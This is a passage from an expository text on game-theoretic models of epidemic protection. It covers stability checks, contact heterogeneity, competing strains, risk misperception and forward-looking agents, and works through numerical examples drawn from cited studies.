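|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.69 | 40% | 0 |
| 2.95 | 35% | 7.7% |
| 7.09 | 25% | 20% |
| Very high | Near 0 | Near 40% |

The disease cannot spread if at least 40 per cent of the population distances (1 − 0.45/0.75 = 0.4). When σ is below 1.69, enough people distance by mistake to stop it spreading. If people choose at random, half of them distance and transmission halves, so mistakes can stop the spread only if R0 is below 2.

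The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that people who distance transmit nothing. If protection leaves 45 per cent of the risk, as in the running example, random choice by healthy people reduces transmission by only 27.5 per cent. Noise could then make the disease-free state stable only if R0, measured with infected people wearing masks, were below 1.38. In the running example it is 2.5, so no amount of noise is enough.

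Noise can increase prevalence. It moves the protected share towards one half, so it reduces protection when most people would otherwise choose it. At CP = 5, prevalence is 28.9 per cent with σ = 1, compared with 22.7 per cent in the Nash equilibrium. Noise lowers prevalence only when CP is above about 9.9, where fewer than half of susceptible people would protect themselves voluntarily. People who protect themselves by mistake still bear its cost, so fewer infections do not necessarily mean lower total costs.

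In the second example of Maitra and colleagues, the disease is endemic. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which half the population distances and 20 per cent is infected. Distancing is a strategic complement near this equilibrium, as in Paarporn and Eksin's cycles. The equilibrium is stable under the logit rule if σ is below 14. At higher values, people are more rational and react so strongly to small differences in payoffs that they overshoot. Under imitation the population also cycles, with an average of 39 per cent distancing and 27 per cent infected, so the equilibrium would understate average prevalence by seven percentage points.

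The theorem behind this example applies only if the two actions have exactly equal payoffs when half the population distances. However, a slight change in the payoffs would move the equilibrium a little without changing whether it is stable, unless σ is very close to 14. A more important limitation is that all the stability results of Maitra and colleagues are local. They show what happens after a small disturbance, while the only evidence about large disturbances comes from simulations from particular starting points. The thresholds 1.69 and 14 also depend on the units of the payoffs, so a modeller can't apply them to another game.

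### A procedure for checking stability

The following steps check an equilibrium under a chosen revision rule.

1. Find every steady state, including those where nobody is infected or everybody takes the same action.
2. At each one, calculate how the rates of change of y and zS respond to small changes in y and zS. These four numbers form the Jacobian matrix. With two equations, the state is locally stable if the sum of the diagonal entries (the trace) is negative and the determinant is positive. For the replicator rule at CP = 5, they are −0.059 and 0.115. The population swings on its way back if the squared trace is less than four times the determinant, as it is here.
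3. Look for cycles and for other stable states. Start simulations from many points, including some close to the corners, and run them for several times as long as a disturbance takes to shrink by half.
4. Repeat the check with another revision rule and with behaviour ten times faster and slower.
5. Simulate a finite number of individuals. *Agent-based models vs ODE models* explains that the differential equations are a good approximation over a limited time if the population is large and few people revise at once.

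The fifth step matters even for a large city. In the earlier example that started at 60 per cent prevalence, the replicator equation reduces the unprotected share to about one in 10²⁰ before it recovers. In a real population, the last unprotected person would have put on a mask long before that. With pure imitation, nobody would then take one off, and prevalence would settle at 11.1 per cent. This steady state is misleading, because at that prevalence a person would get a higher payoff without a mask. To detect such cases, the modeller should calculate the payoff of every action, including those nobody takes. Letting a few people try an action at random, or using the Smith rule, removes the false steady state.

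Averages can match the equilibrium even when behaviour keeps cycling. When Maitra and colleagues set σ at 14.5, just above the threshold, the population never settled, yet the share distancing averaged 50 per cent and the average payoff difference was zero, the same as at equilibrium. Modellers should therefore plot the whole path and check whether the swings are still shrinking at the end.

A simulation can also produce swings that the equations do not contain. If a program updates the running example once a day by adding the daily rates of change, small swings grow by about 3 per cent per day, even though the equilibrium is stable. They shrink only if the step is shorter than about half a day. If swings disappear with a shorter step, the program caused them, unless people all revise their choices together once a day, for example after the evening news.

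## Allowing for unequal contacts and competing strains

The running example assumes all susceptible people are alike, so they all become undecided about masks at the same prevalence. But a bus driver may meet fifty people a day, and a retired person living alone may meet two. An average person represents both poorly when they make different choices about protection, because prevalence then depends on which of them is undecided. A single average disease can also mislead when two strains circulate and one is more dangerous.

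### Groups with different numbers of contacts

Satapathi and Hota sort people into groups by their number of contacts, d. Let m(d) be the share of the population with d contacts, y(d) the share of that group who are infected, and D the average number of contacts. People with many contacts turn up more often among other people's contacts, in proportion to d. If infected people protect themselves, the probability that a randomly chosen contact passes on the disease is therefore

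Θ = the sum over all groups of (d/D) m(d) βP y(d),

where βP is now the transmission rate per contact. An unprotected person with d contacts catches the disease at rate Θd, and a protected one at rate αΘd. Protection saves her L(1 − α)Θd per day, so she uses it once

Θ > CP/(L(1 − α)d).

The risk per contact at which someone starts protecting herself is inversely proportional to d, her number of contacts. Someone with three times as many contacts therefore starts at a third of the risk per contact. If everyone has the same number of contacts, the rule is the same as in the single-population game.

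The model records how many contacts each person has but not who those contacts are. Hota and Sundaram (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Vaccination Against Networked SIS Epidemics and Impacts of Human Decision-Making*, note that this approximation works best when people change contacts faster than the disease spreads. It should therefore suit train passengers better than members of a household.

### Two groups instead of one

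Suppose half of the population has 5 contacts and the other half has 15, and βP is 0.05 per contact. The average person has 10 contacts and a total transmission rate of 0.5, as in the running example, and all other values stay the same.

At CP = 5, Θ settles at 1.8 per cent. Without a mask, someone with 15 contacts then has a daily infection risk of 27 per cent, and someone with 5 contacts has a risk of 9 per cent. A mask is worth its cost only when the risk is above 11.4 per cent, so everyone in the first group wears one and no one in the second does. The following table, calculated from the model's equations, compares the two groups with a single average group.

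| Protection cost CP | Prevalence, one group | Prevalence, two groups | Unprotected, 5 contacts | Unprotected, 15 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.6% | 23.0% | 9% | 0% |
| 5 | 22.7% | 34.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 8 | 36.4% | 34.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 12 | 54.5% | 34.7% | 100% | Under 1% |
| 15 | 60.0% | 42.4% | 100% | 19% |
| 20 | 60.0% | 54.8% | 100% | 77% |

The single-group model underestimates prevalence when masks are cheap and overestimates it when they are expensive. When masks are cheap, the undecided people are those with few contacts, and a mask is worthwhile for them only if the disease is common. When masks are expensive, the undecided people are those with many contacts, who find a mask worthwhile at a much lower prevalence. Even a modest difference in contacts affects the result. If the groups had 8 and 12 contacts, prevalence at CP = 5 would be 28.6 per cent.

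For costs between about 4 and 12, everyone with 15 contacts wears a mask and nobody with 5 does, so changing the cost within this range doesn't affect prevalence. In the single-group model, prevalence triples over the same range. If people had many different numbers of contacts, the population would respond to changes in cost in a series of smaller steps.

The recovery rate also affects prevalence when contacts are unequal. If γ rises from 0.2 to 0.3 at CP = 5, prevalence falls from 34.6 to 13.8 per cent. In the single-group game, prevalence stayed the same because enough people stopped wearing masks to offset the faster recovery. Here, people with 5 contacts were already not wearing masks, and only 13 per cent of susceptible people with 15 contacts stop wearing theirs.

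At CP = 5, 38 per cent of the well-connected group is infected, compared with 31 per cent of the other group. Anyone who compared the two groups without accounting for their different numbers of contacts might wrongly conclude that masks cause infections.

### One equilibrium for any mix of contacts

Satapathi and Hota prove that the game has exactly one endemic equilibrium for any number of groups, provided the disease would persist if no healthy person used protection. When βP is the same for everyone, this requires βP times the average of d², divided by γD, to be above 1. The square appears because well-connected people are more likely both to catch the disease and to pass it on. In the two-group example the ratio is 3.1, compared with 2.5 for a single group with the same average d.

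To see why there is only one equilibrium, suppose everyone with at least a certain number of contacts uses protection. Raising that cutoff leaves more people unprotected, so Θ rises. People just below the new cutoff also have more contacts than those just below the old one, so they would want protection even at a lower Θ. The incentive to protect at the cutoff therefore grows as the cutoff rises, and only one cutoff can match what people want. At most one group contains both protected and unprotected susceptible people.

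In a simulation with equal numbers of people who have 1, 2, 3 and 4 contacts, Satapathi and Hota set α at 0.5, βP at 0.6, γ at 0.3 and L at 20. When protection cost 10, susceptible people with 3 or 4 contacts ended up using it and the others did not. When it cost 8, those with 2 contacts split, and by the model's equations about 9 per cent of them go unprotected. The discussion of the theorem names the wrong group for this case, since the group that splits is the one just below the cutoff. The proof assumes that behaviour adjusts much faster than the disease and does not establish that the population reaches the equilibrium, so the evidence that it does comes from simulations like these.

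They also compared three populations with an average of 10.5 contacts. Prevalence was highest where most people had close to the average number and lowest where half had 1 or 2 contacts and half had 19 or 20. The table above shows that this ranking does not always hold. When a disease can barely persist with everyone protected, a well-connected group can sustain it where people with an average number of contacts could not. Unequal contacts therefore raise prevalence if masks are cheap.

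A larger share of well-connected people can also mean less disease. In another simulation, people with 3 or 4 contacts transmitted the disease at a rate of 0.1 per contact, and people with 1 or 2 contacts at a rate of 0.6. Prevalence tended to fall as the share of people with 4 contacts grew. A modeller therefore needs to know how infectious each group is as well as how many contacts its members have.

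### Full protection and recovery software

Trajanovski, Hayel and colleagues (2015) studied an SIS game on computer networks in which each computer's owner can either buy complete protection or go without and use recovery software after an infection. Hota and Sundaram explain that owners in this game compare the price of protection with the steady-state probability of infection. Trajanovski and colleagues worked out the equilibria for particular kinds of network, including those in which every computer is linked to every other.

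In a large network of that last kind, fully protected computers drop out of the epidemic altogether. If a share u of computers is unprotected, each of these is infected a share 1 − γ/(βu) of the time. Let c be the price of protection divided by the cost of being infected all the time. Owners are indifferent when the two are equal, so

u = γ/(β(1 − c)).

With β = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and c = 0.25, 53 per cent of computers are unprotected. A quarter of these are infected at any time, or 13 per cent of the whole network. If better recovery software raises γ to 0.3, the unprotected share rises to 80 per cent and prevalence to 20 per cent. Nobody gains from the better software, because everyone's expected cost still equals the price of protection. Prevalence falls only once γ exceeds 0.375, when nobody buys protection.

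Faster recovery makes each infection less harmful here, so owners tolerate more infections, as in the mask game when a shorter illness reduces L.

Omic, Orda and Van Mieghem (2009) let each owner choose how quickly their own computer recovers. According to Hota and Sundaram, the equivalent of the reproduction number never falls below 1 at equilibrium. This is because owners have no reason to pay for faster recovery once the virus can no longer spread.

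### When people misjudge the risk

People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Hota and Sundaram add this tendency to a vaccination game on a network. The vaccine works completely and costs a fraction c of the loss from being infected. In their simulations, people perceive a true probability x as

w(x) = exp(−(−ln x)^a),

where a = 1 means that they judge correctly and smaller values mean greater distortion. With a = 0.5, a risk of 5 per cent feels like 18 per cent and a risk of 90 per cent feels like 72. For every value of a, perception is accurate at 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

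With or without this distortion, there is one equilibrium, in which people with more than a certain number of contacts vaccinate. The distortion leads more people to vaccinate if the vaccine costs less than 37 per cent of the loss from infection, and fewer if it costs more. This is because people vaccinate when the perceived risk reaches c. With a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a true risk of 0.5 per cent is enough to persuade them, but at c = 0.8 the true risk has to reach 95 per cent. This result holds for any distribution of contacts. As in Bauch and Earn's game, voluntary vaccination still can't eradicate the disease.

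Hota and Sundaram's numerical example is a network in which people have between 1 and 100 contacts and the share with d contacts is proportional to 1/d³. Their formulas imply that, at c = 0.8, people with more than 71 contacts vaccinate if they judge the risk correctly, but nobody does if a is 0.5. They also imply that a planner could eliminate the disease by vaccinating everyone with more than 14 contacts, about 0.2 per cent of the population. Hota and Sundaram report that the optimal policy also vaccinates many people with a single contact. This seems to be a mistake, since the extra vaccinations would cost money without preventing any infections.

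One recommendation is to bring the price of a vaccine below the level at which people perceive probabilities accurately, so that their bias favours vaccination. This advice depends on the vaccine being perfect, because protection that removes only part of the risk, such as a mask, can become less attractive when people overestimate small probabilities.

In the running example at CP = 5, undecided people have a daily risk of 11.4 per cent without a mask and 5.1 per cent with one. If a is 0.5, they perceive these risks as 22.9 and 17.8 per cent. Both risks seem larger, but the difference between them shrinks from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points, so the mask no longer seems worth its cost. People wait to wear one until their daily risk reaches 16.8 per cent, and prevalence rises from 22.7 to 33.6 per cent. For a perfect mask at the same cost, the risk at which people start wearing it would instead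 fall from 6.3 to about 0.05 per cent. Modellers who include misjudged risks therefore have to apply the distortion to the risk both with and without protection.

### Choosing how many people to meet

The models so far take people's contacts as given. *Interaction, Protection and Epidemics* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) lets people choose both how much to interact and whether to buy protection. Unlike in the partner-choice model of Talamàs and Vohra, they do not choose whom to meet. Protection is complete and has a fixed price. People enjoy interaction up to a point, but anyone who catches the disease in the first of two periods loses the benefits of the second.

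This game also has a single equilibrium. People who buy protection interact as much as they like, while the others reduce their contacts. Reducing contacts is a substitute for protection, so fewer people buy protection than if everyone's contacts were fixed. More people also catch the disease, provided that some but not all people buy protection in both cases.

For example, suppose that an amount of interaction k gives a benefit of 1 − (1 − k)² per period, so the best amount without disease is k = 1. Without protection, 2 per cent of people catch the disease from outside the population, and each case would lead to 1.5 others at normal levels of interaction. Protection costs 0.2. The formulas of Goyal and Vigier then give these results:

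| | Fixed interaction | Chosen interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Share buying protection | 40% | 32% |
| Interaction of unprotected people | 1 | 0.91 |
| Infection risk of an unprotected person | 20.0% | 19.1% |
| Share of the population infected | 12.0% | 13.0% |

Unprotected people are slightly safer because they meet fewer others, but there are more of them. Letting people choose how much they interact also creates a second externality. Someone who buys protection goes out more and takes up a larger share of other people's meetings, which makes those meetings safer. A public programme that pays for protection may therefore be worthwhile in this model even where it would be unnecessary in a model with fixed contacts.

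As the disease becomes more contagious, people at first respond only by interacting less. Past a certain level of contagiousness, they begin to buy protection, interaction recovers, and infections may start to fall. Protection also rises when people value interaction more. Goyal and Vigier contrast this with models that have no protection, in which valuing interaction more leads to more infections.

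They also consider two communities, one of which values interaction more. That community has more protection and less infection even when the two are separate. Mixing widens the gap, as the people who value interaction less cut back on protection and catch the disease more often.

They cite a British survey by Wellings and colleagues as supporting evidence, in which people who had new partners more often were also more likely to use condoms. This correlation fits their model, where protection leads people to have more contacts, but it fits the contact thresholds of Satapathi and Hota equally well, where having more contacts leads people to use protection. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to observe whether people increase their contacts after protection becomes cheaper.

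### Two strains and mutation

When two strains circulate, a susceptible person has to weigh both at once. In the model of *Bi-Virus SIS Epidemic Propagation under Mutation and Game-theoretic Protection Adoption*, nobody can have both strains at the same time, and protection multiplies the risk from each by the same α. Give each strain its own transmission rate β, recovery rate γ, infection loss L and prevalence y, and let strain 1 have the higher transmission rate and reproduction number. Susceptible people are indifferent when

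(1 − α)(β1L1y1 + β2L2y2) = CP.

The cost of protection again falls into one of three ranges, in which all, some or none of the susceptible people use it. The proof that the equilibrium is unique assumes that both strains spread fairly easily even when everyone is protected. The important change from the single-strain game is that when people are indifferent between using protection and not, this now fixes a weighted sum of the two strains' prevalences, so total prevalence can change while the cost of protection stays the same.

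The direction and rate of mutation determine whether both strains survive. If the weaker strain can mutate into the stronger but not the reverse, the weaker one dies out and the game reduces to the single-strain case. If the stronger strain mutates into the weaker at rate q, both can persist as long as q is below β1γ2/β2 − γ1. Above that rate, only the weaker strain can persist.

The simulations use reproduction numbers of 6.5 and 2.5, transmission rates of 0.65 and 0.5, infection losses of 100 and 70, and α = 0.65. These parameters give a critical mutation rate of 0.16. The following values, calculated from the model, show how mutation affects people's willingness to pay for protection.

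| Mutation rate q | Surviving strains | All protect if CP is below | None protect if CP is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Both, mostly the stronger | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| 0.13 | Both, mostly the weaker | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.19 | Only the weaker | 4.7 | 7.4 |

At CP = 7, increasing q from 0.13 to 0.19 raises total prevalence from 51 to 57 per cent. The remaining strain is less dangerous to a healthy person at any given prevalence, so more people have to be ill before a healthy person wants protection. A health authority that saw only total case numbers might mistake the increase for a failure of protection, although a healthy person's expected loss has not changed.

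The critical mutation rate does not depend on how many people protect themselves. Protection weakens both strains equally, so it can suppress the disease but does not affect which strain wins. This would change if a mask or vaccine worked better against one strain than the other, a case the model does not cover.

### Two viruses and strategic distancing

Catalano, Paarporn and Gracy (2026), in *Analysis of a Competitive Bivirus SIS Epidemic Model*, leave out mutation but let infected people choose distancing too. Two viruses compete for the same hosts, and distancing multiplies a person's contact with others by a factor between 0 and 1. Healthy people weigh the cost of distancing against their perceived risk from both viruses, while infected people weigh that cost against a penalty for exposing others, which can differ between the viruses.

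Without mutation, the two viruses can coexist in a steady state only if their reproduction numbers are exactly equal, no matter how much people fear each virus. Since this is unlikely, one virus normally drives out the other. If infected people always distance, the virus with the higher reproduction number prevails, as it would in a model without behaviour.

The behaviour of infected people can reverse this outcome. Suppose the reproduction numbers are 3 for the first virus and 2.5 for the second, and distancing halves contact. If all infected people distance, the numbers fall to 1.5 and 1.25, and the first virus wins. If only people with the first virus distance, perhaps because those with the second treat it as a harmless cold, the numbers are 1.5 and 2.5, and the second virus wins. Distancing by healthy people reduces both numbers in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which virus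 wins.

Infected people also determine whether both viruses can die out. Healthy people stop distancing as infections become rare, so only distancing by the infected can keep the reproduction numbers below 1.

When only the first virus survives and some healthy people distance themselves, its prevalence is the cost of distancing divided by twice the perceived risk factor. People in this model react to the number of cases, not to their actual chance of infection. So, unlike in the running example, a higher transmission rate does not change prevalence unless people's perception of the risk also changes.

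In the standard model of two competing viruses, more of one always means less of the other, and mathematicians use this ordering to show that nearly every epidemic settles to a steady state. Catalano and colleagues prove that distancing breaks the ordering, so the usual argument no longer excludes cycles or chaos. Losing the ordering does not imply that either will occur, since the single-strain mask game also lacks it and still settles to a steady state under the replicator rule.

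Catalano and colleagues found apparent cycles in simulations of two viruses when they made distancing more attractive if other people also distance. The same kind of reinforcement produced lasting cycles with a single virus in Paarporn and Eksin's model. When one of the two viruses had a slightly higher reproduction number, it kept cycling while the other died out, but from some starting points the same population settled at a steady level of that virus.

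## Allowing for people who plan ahead

So far, a healthy person in the running example has counted an infection as a loss of 80, whatever happens afterwards. Someone who plans ahead would also consider that avoiding an infection today may only postpone it, that some diseases leave her immune, and that a treatment may become available. Each of these changes how much a mask is worth to her now.

### What an infection costs someone who looks ahead

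Maitra, Hota and Srivastava (2023), in *SIS Epidemic Propagation Under Strategic Non-Myopic Protection*, treat protection against an SIS disease as a game between people who also weigh the future. To see what difference this can make, take the running example and let VS and VI be the total future losses that a healthy and an infected person expect, discounted at rate ρ. An infection then costs a healthy person X = L + VI − VS. If λ = βPy is her daily risk without a mask and prevalence is steady,

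ρVS = the smaller of λX and CP + αλX

ρVI = CP + γ(VS − VI).

She wears a mask if (1 − α)λX is above CP. This is the myopic rule with X in place of L. When she is indifferent, the two equations give

X = L − αCP/((1 − α)(ρ + γ)).

At CP = 5, she loses 9.09 on each healthy day, with or without a mask. On a day of illness she loses only the 5 for the mask, because L already covers the harm of the infection. Five days of illness therefore reduce her daily losses by a total of 5 × 4.09, or about 20, so she counts an infection as a loss of 60 instead of 80. Discounting at an ordinary rate, such as 5 per cent a year, makes almost no difference over five days.

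She therefore needs a higher risk before she wears a mask, and prevalence rises:

| Protection cost CP | Prevalence, myopic people | Prevalence, people who plan ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 22.7% | 30.5% |
| 8 | 36.4% | 60.0% |
| 12 | 54.5% | 60.0% |

Planning ahead leaves people worse off on average, although each person chooses correctly for herself. At CP = 5, the average cost per day is 8.16 when people are myopic and 9.09 when they plan ahead. Myopic people overestimate how much a mask benefits them, which happens to offset part of the externality.

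The recovery rate also affects prevalence again when people plan ahead. In the myopic game it had no effect as long as some healthy people wore masks and others didn't. With planning, raising the recovery rate γ from 0.2 to 0.3 at CP = 5 lowers prevalence from 30.5 to 27.4 per cent, because a shorter illness gives a shorter break from the risk of infection.

Immunity weakens the case for a mask further. Suppose recovery brings ten days of immunity on average, so that prevalence is 20 per cent if no healthy person wears a mask. A mask is then worth 4.4 per day to a myopic person but only 2.3 to someone who plans ahead. An approaching treatment strengthens the case. If a drug that makes new infections harmless is about to arrive, avoiding infection now means avoiding the harm for good, so someone who plans ahead counts the full 80 again.

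### A plan that reproduces the epidemic

These calculations hold prevalence constant. During an outbreak prevalence changes, so the best plan depends on the course of the epidemic, which depends on everybody's plans. In a mean-field equilibrium, the plan is the best one for each person given the epidemic, and the epidemic is the one that results when everybody follows the plan. *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization* (Liu and Dayanıklı, 2026) defines this equilibrium for a population with several groups, each with its own plan.

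A modeller can look for such an equilibrium by repeating four steps:

1. Guess the course of prevalence from the first day to the last.
2. Work backwards from the last day to find a person's best action on each day.
3. Run the epidemic forwards with everyone taking those actions.
4. Compare the resulting prevalence with the guess, and move the guess part of the way towards it.

The number of infections is known only for the first day and the value of being healthy only for the last, so each calculation depends on the other's results. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dynamic Population Games* that this difficulty has limited the practical use of mean-field games.

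A dynamic population game simplifies what people foresee. *Learning to Mitigate Epidemic Risks* (Hota, Maitra and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to epidemics. People in its model consider how an action will affect their own health later, but assume that prevalence and other people's behaviour will stay as they are today. They update this forecast as the epidemic changes. Modellers can then use the same revision rules as in an ordinary population game, such as the logit rule.

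In a steady state, the assumption that infection levels will stay the same is correct, so the two approaches agree. Early in an outbreak, it can be badly wrong. Suppose an SIR disease has β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, and 0.1 per cent of the population is infected. Someone who expects that level to persist would estimate a 5 per cent chance of catching the disease in the next 100 days. But if nobody changes their behaviour, about 89 per cent of people will catch it. That person may turn down a vaccine they would want if they could foresee the outbreak.

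### Choosing between a vaccine, a test and a social life

The earlier dynamic population game in *A Dynamic Population Model of Strategic Interaction and Migration under Epidemic Risk* (Elokda, Bolognani and Hota, 2021) lets people choose how many others to meet and where to move. Hota and colleagues add vaccination and testing. Each day, a person either meets up to five others, tries to get a vaccine, or tries to get a test, and vaccines and tests are both in short supply. People who have never been infected, who are infected without symptoms, or who have recovered without knowing they were ill cannot tell which of these groups they are in, so they must all follow the same plan, based on how common each condition is.

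Immunity is permanent in this model, so every stationary equilibrium is free of disease. Hota and colleagues simulate what happens before the epidemic reaches equilibrium.

The paper compares people who value tomorrow's payoff at 90 per cent of today's with people who value it at 99.9 per cent. The second group had a much lower peak of infections and used more tests and vaccines, but had about the same amount of social contact overall. Although the paper calls the first group myopic, these people still look roughly ten days ahead. People who cared only about today would have no reason to get vaccinated or tested, because both lower today's payoff and help only later.

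A rough calculation shows why people who give more weight to the future have more reason to vaccinate. Suppose a lockdown limits people to three contacts a day but exempts those who know they are immune. With the paper's values, two extra contacts raise a vaccinated person's payoff by 0.4 per day, while getting vaccinated lowers her payoff by 10. If she values each day at 90 per cent of the one before, the extra contacts are worth 3.6 in total, and at 99 per cent they are worth almost 40. Much of the reason to vaccinate is therefore freedom from the lockdown. Consistent with this, fewer people in the simulations got vaccinated, and the peak was slightly higher, when the lockdown also applied to people who knew they were immune.

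A cheaper vaccine can make the outbreak worse. When the price fell from 10 to 1 and supply stayed at 1 per cent of the population per day, more people queued for the same number of doses. Fewer people got tested, so fewer of those infected without symptoms isolated themselves, and infections without symptoms reached a much higher peak.

Two of the model's assumptions strengthen this effect. Nobody can seek a vaccine and a test on the same day, and a positive test speeds up recovery. An infected person without symptoms has a 5 per cent chance of recovering each day, or 20 per cent once a test has found the infection. A modeller should check whether the result holds without these assumptions before advising against a lower price.

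### When today's prevalence is enough

Toxvaerd finds that people in his SIS model behave myopically on the way to the steady state, meaning that they need to know only today's prevalence to decide, although they are fully rational and care about the future. They still take the length of an illness into account, so the formula for their critical prevalence includes the recovery rate and the discount rate.

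Being able to choose again tomorrow does not fully explain this, because the loss from an infection also depends on the future cost of being healthy. Above the critical prevalence, that cost is c, the cost of complete protection. It is still c at the critical prevalence, where people are indifferent. The loss from an infection therefore stays the same as prevalence falls to the critical level.

Below the critical prevalence, healthy people currently lose less than c, so becoming infected is a bigger loss for them. In the earlier example, where an illness lasts a year on average and the loss while ill is h per year, the loss from an infection is about 0.95h when the disease is very rare and 0.76h at the critical prevalence of 13.1 per cent. But as prevalence falls, the risk of infection falls faster than this loss rises, so people still go without protection. The same kind of rule holds for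 the leaky masks in the running example, where the critical prevalence is 30.5 per cent at CP = 5.

The rule fails if people expect something to interrupt the epidemic, because today's prevalence is then no longer all they need to know. In Toxvaerd's example, a healthy person protects herself when prevalence is at least 13.1 per cent. If a free and perfect vaccine were about to arrive, she would protect herself from 10.5 per cent upwards.

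### Distancing during a single outbreak

In an SIR outbreak, prevalence rises and falls once, and anyone still uninfected at the end escapes infection. A person's chance of escaping depends on the whole course of the outbreak. Modellers had to compute equilibrium distancing numerically until *Understanding Nash epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2025) gave an exact solution for one version of the problem.

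In their model, k is the number of people one case would infect if everybody was susceptible and behaved as they do now. Without distancing it equals R0. Lowering it costs (R0 − k)² per unit of time, where one unit is the average length of an infection, and an infection costs H. Nobody knows whether they are infected or immune, so everyone distances equally. The equilibrium is

k = R0 − (H sf/2)y,

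where y is prevalence and sf is the share of the population that is never infected.

To derive the formula, let s be the share of people who are still susceptible. A susceptible person who avoids infection today has probability sf/s of never being infected, so avoiding it saves her H sf/s on average. She is susceptible with probability s, so the s's cancel and the benefit of reducing her contacts slightly is H sf y. Setting this equal to the cost of doing so, 2(R0 − k), gives the formula.

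Take R0 = 4 and H = 400, one of the cases that Schnyder and colleagues plot. An infection is then as bad as 25 infectious periods of complete isolation, or 125 days if an infection lasts five days. Their solution gives sf = 0.179, so

k = 4 − 35.7y.

Every percentage point of prevalence lowers k by 0.36. At the peak, k is about 1.25 and 7.7 per cent of the population is infected, compared with a peak of 40 per cent without distancing. Distancing has a smaller effect on total infections, reducing the share of people who catch the disease from 98 to 82 per cent.

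Total infections remain high because people never reduce k below 1. The outbreak declines only once enough people are immune, and at least 75 per cent of the population must catch the disease before it ends. What distancing prevents is some of the infections beyond that point. (The 2024 preprint, *Nash epidemics*, has total cases rising with distancing, a slip that the published version corrects.)

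With R0 at 4, people hardly distance if H is below about 59. If H is between 59 and 139, they distance briefly around the peak, which lowers the peak but prevents few infections. Above 139, they distance for longer and prevent considerably more infections.

Schnyder and colleagues suggest that authorities could teach people the simple rule that distancing should be proportional to prevalence. The proportionality factor, H sf/2, is hard to set because nobody knows at the start of an outbreak how many people will escape infection. For very large H, sf approaches 1/R0, but using that value in the example would give a factor of 50 instead of 35.7. The rule also assumes that no vaccine is coming soon. By their rough criterion, a vaccine would change behaviour noticeably if it arrived within H/R0² infectious periods, which is 25 in the example.

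In this first model, distancing by infected people has no effect on transmission. *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, December 2025) extends the model so that transmission depends on how both people in an encounter behave. Distancing is still proportional to prevalence and to the harm of being infected, and it is stronger when a susceptible person can do more to reduce her own risk.

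The gradual response depends on how the cost of distancing rises. With a quadratic cost, the first small reduction in contacts costs almost nothing, so people start distancing as soon as there are any infections. *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (Olson and Reluga, 2026) studies a disease without recovery and a cost that rises in proportion to distancing, up to a finite cost for complete isolation. In the only equilibrium, people wait and later lock down completely. This is also the best public policy, in line with Toxvaerd's result that private choices are efficient when nobody recovers.

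### When people stop vaccinating

Linear costs also produce a sudden switch in vaccination, but in the opposite order. In Liu and Dayanıklı's SIR model, susceptible people choose how much to socialise and at what rate to seek vaccination, up to a maximum. The cost of vaccination is proportional to that rate. Liu and Dayanıklı prove that in equilibrium, each group vaccinates at the maximum rate until a certain date and then stops for good. If the vaccine is too expensive, the group never starts.

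A susceptible person compares the expected cost of becoming immune through vaccination with the total loss she expects if she remains susceptible. If the expected loss is larger, she vaccinates as fast as she can. With a linear cost, she has no reason to choose an intermediate rate. The expected loss shrinks as less of the epidemic remains, so once it falls below the cost of vaccination, it stays below. If the vaccine costs a tenth as much as an infection, people stop vaccinating when their remaining chance of infection falls to roughly 10 per cent, ignoring the cost of distancing.

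Doncel, Gast and Gaujal earlier found a similar pattern in a model without distancing. According to Liu and Dayanıklı, people in that model stop vaccinating sooner than a planner would want.

The single date depends on the assumption that people don't discount the future. If they did, they might put off vaccination while the disease was still rare, as in Francis's model, where everyone waits until prevalence reaches a critical level. The stopping date may also depend on when the model ends, because infections after the last day don't count. Liu and Dayanıklı simulate 80 days, and a longer simulation would show whether the date moves. Their proof that an equilibrium exists applies only to sufficiently short periods and assumes that people would rather be vaccinated than infected.

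The analysis also covers people who bear an extra cost when prevalence in the whole population is high, because the news worries them. These people keep vaccinating longer, and under certain conditions on the parameters there is still a single stopping date.

### When the myopic model is good enough

The myopic model works best for protection that people can start and stop at any time, against a recurrent disease near its steady state. Even then, the modeller should work out how much planning ahead would change the loss from an infection. When some healthy people wear masks and others don't, the loss falls by a share of about

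αCP/((1 − α)γL).

In the running example, this share is 15 per cent at CP = 3 and 26 per cent at CP = 5. If the share is below about 10 per cent, the error is probably smaller than the uncertainty about L. Above that, the modeller can keep the myopic formulas for the steady state and replace L with the reduced loss X. The correction is smaller when protection works well or the illness is short.

For a single outbreak, the myopic model exaggerates early distancing. In the example with R0 = 4, someone who treated every avoided infection as a full gain would respond to the first cases 5.6 times as strongly as the equilibrium rule prescribes. The model is also unsuitable when people know that a vaccine is coming or a lockdown is about to end.

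Vaccination and testing need a forward-looking model because their benefits come later. Some modellers instead add a term for the risk of future infection to a myopic payoff. Hota and colleagues point out that this term combines the discount rate, the discomfort of illness and its length in a single number. A model with such a term may fit past behaviour well, but it cannot show how people would respond if only one of the three changed, for example if a new drug shortened the illness.

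Often nobody knows how far ahead people plan, so it is safer to calculate both extremes and report the range. In the running example at CP = 5, the range is 22.7 to 30.5 per cent.

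## Measuring the inputs and testing the predicted behaviour

To apply a protection game to a real disease, a modeller needs the relative susceptibility α, the strength of source control, the infection loss L, the protection cost CP, and the prevalence that people believe they face. Trials measure how well masks and bed nets work, but seldom in the form used in the model. The rest has to come from surveys and observed choices. The modeller also needs evidence that people respond to risk and to each other roughly as the game assumes.

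### Estimating α for masks

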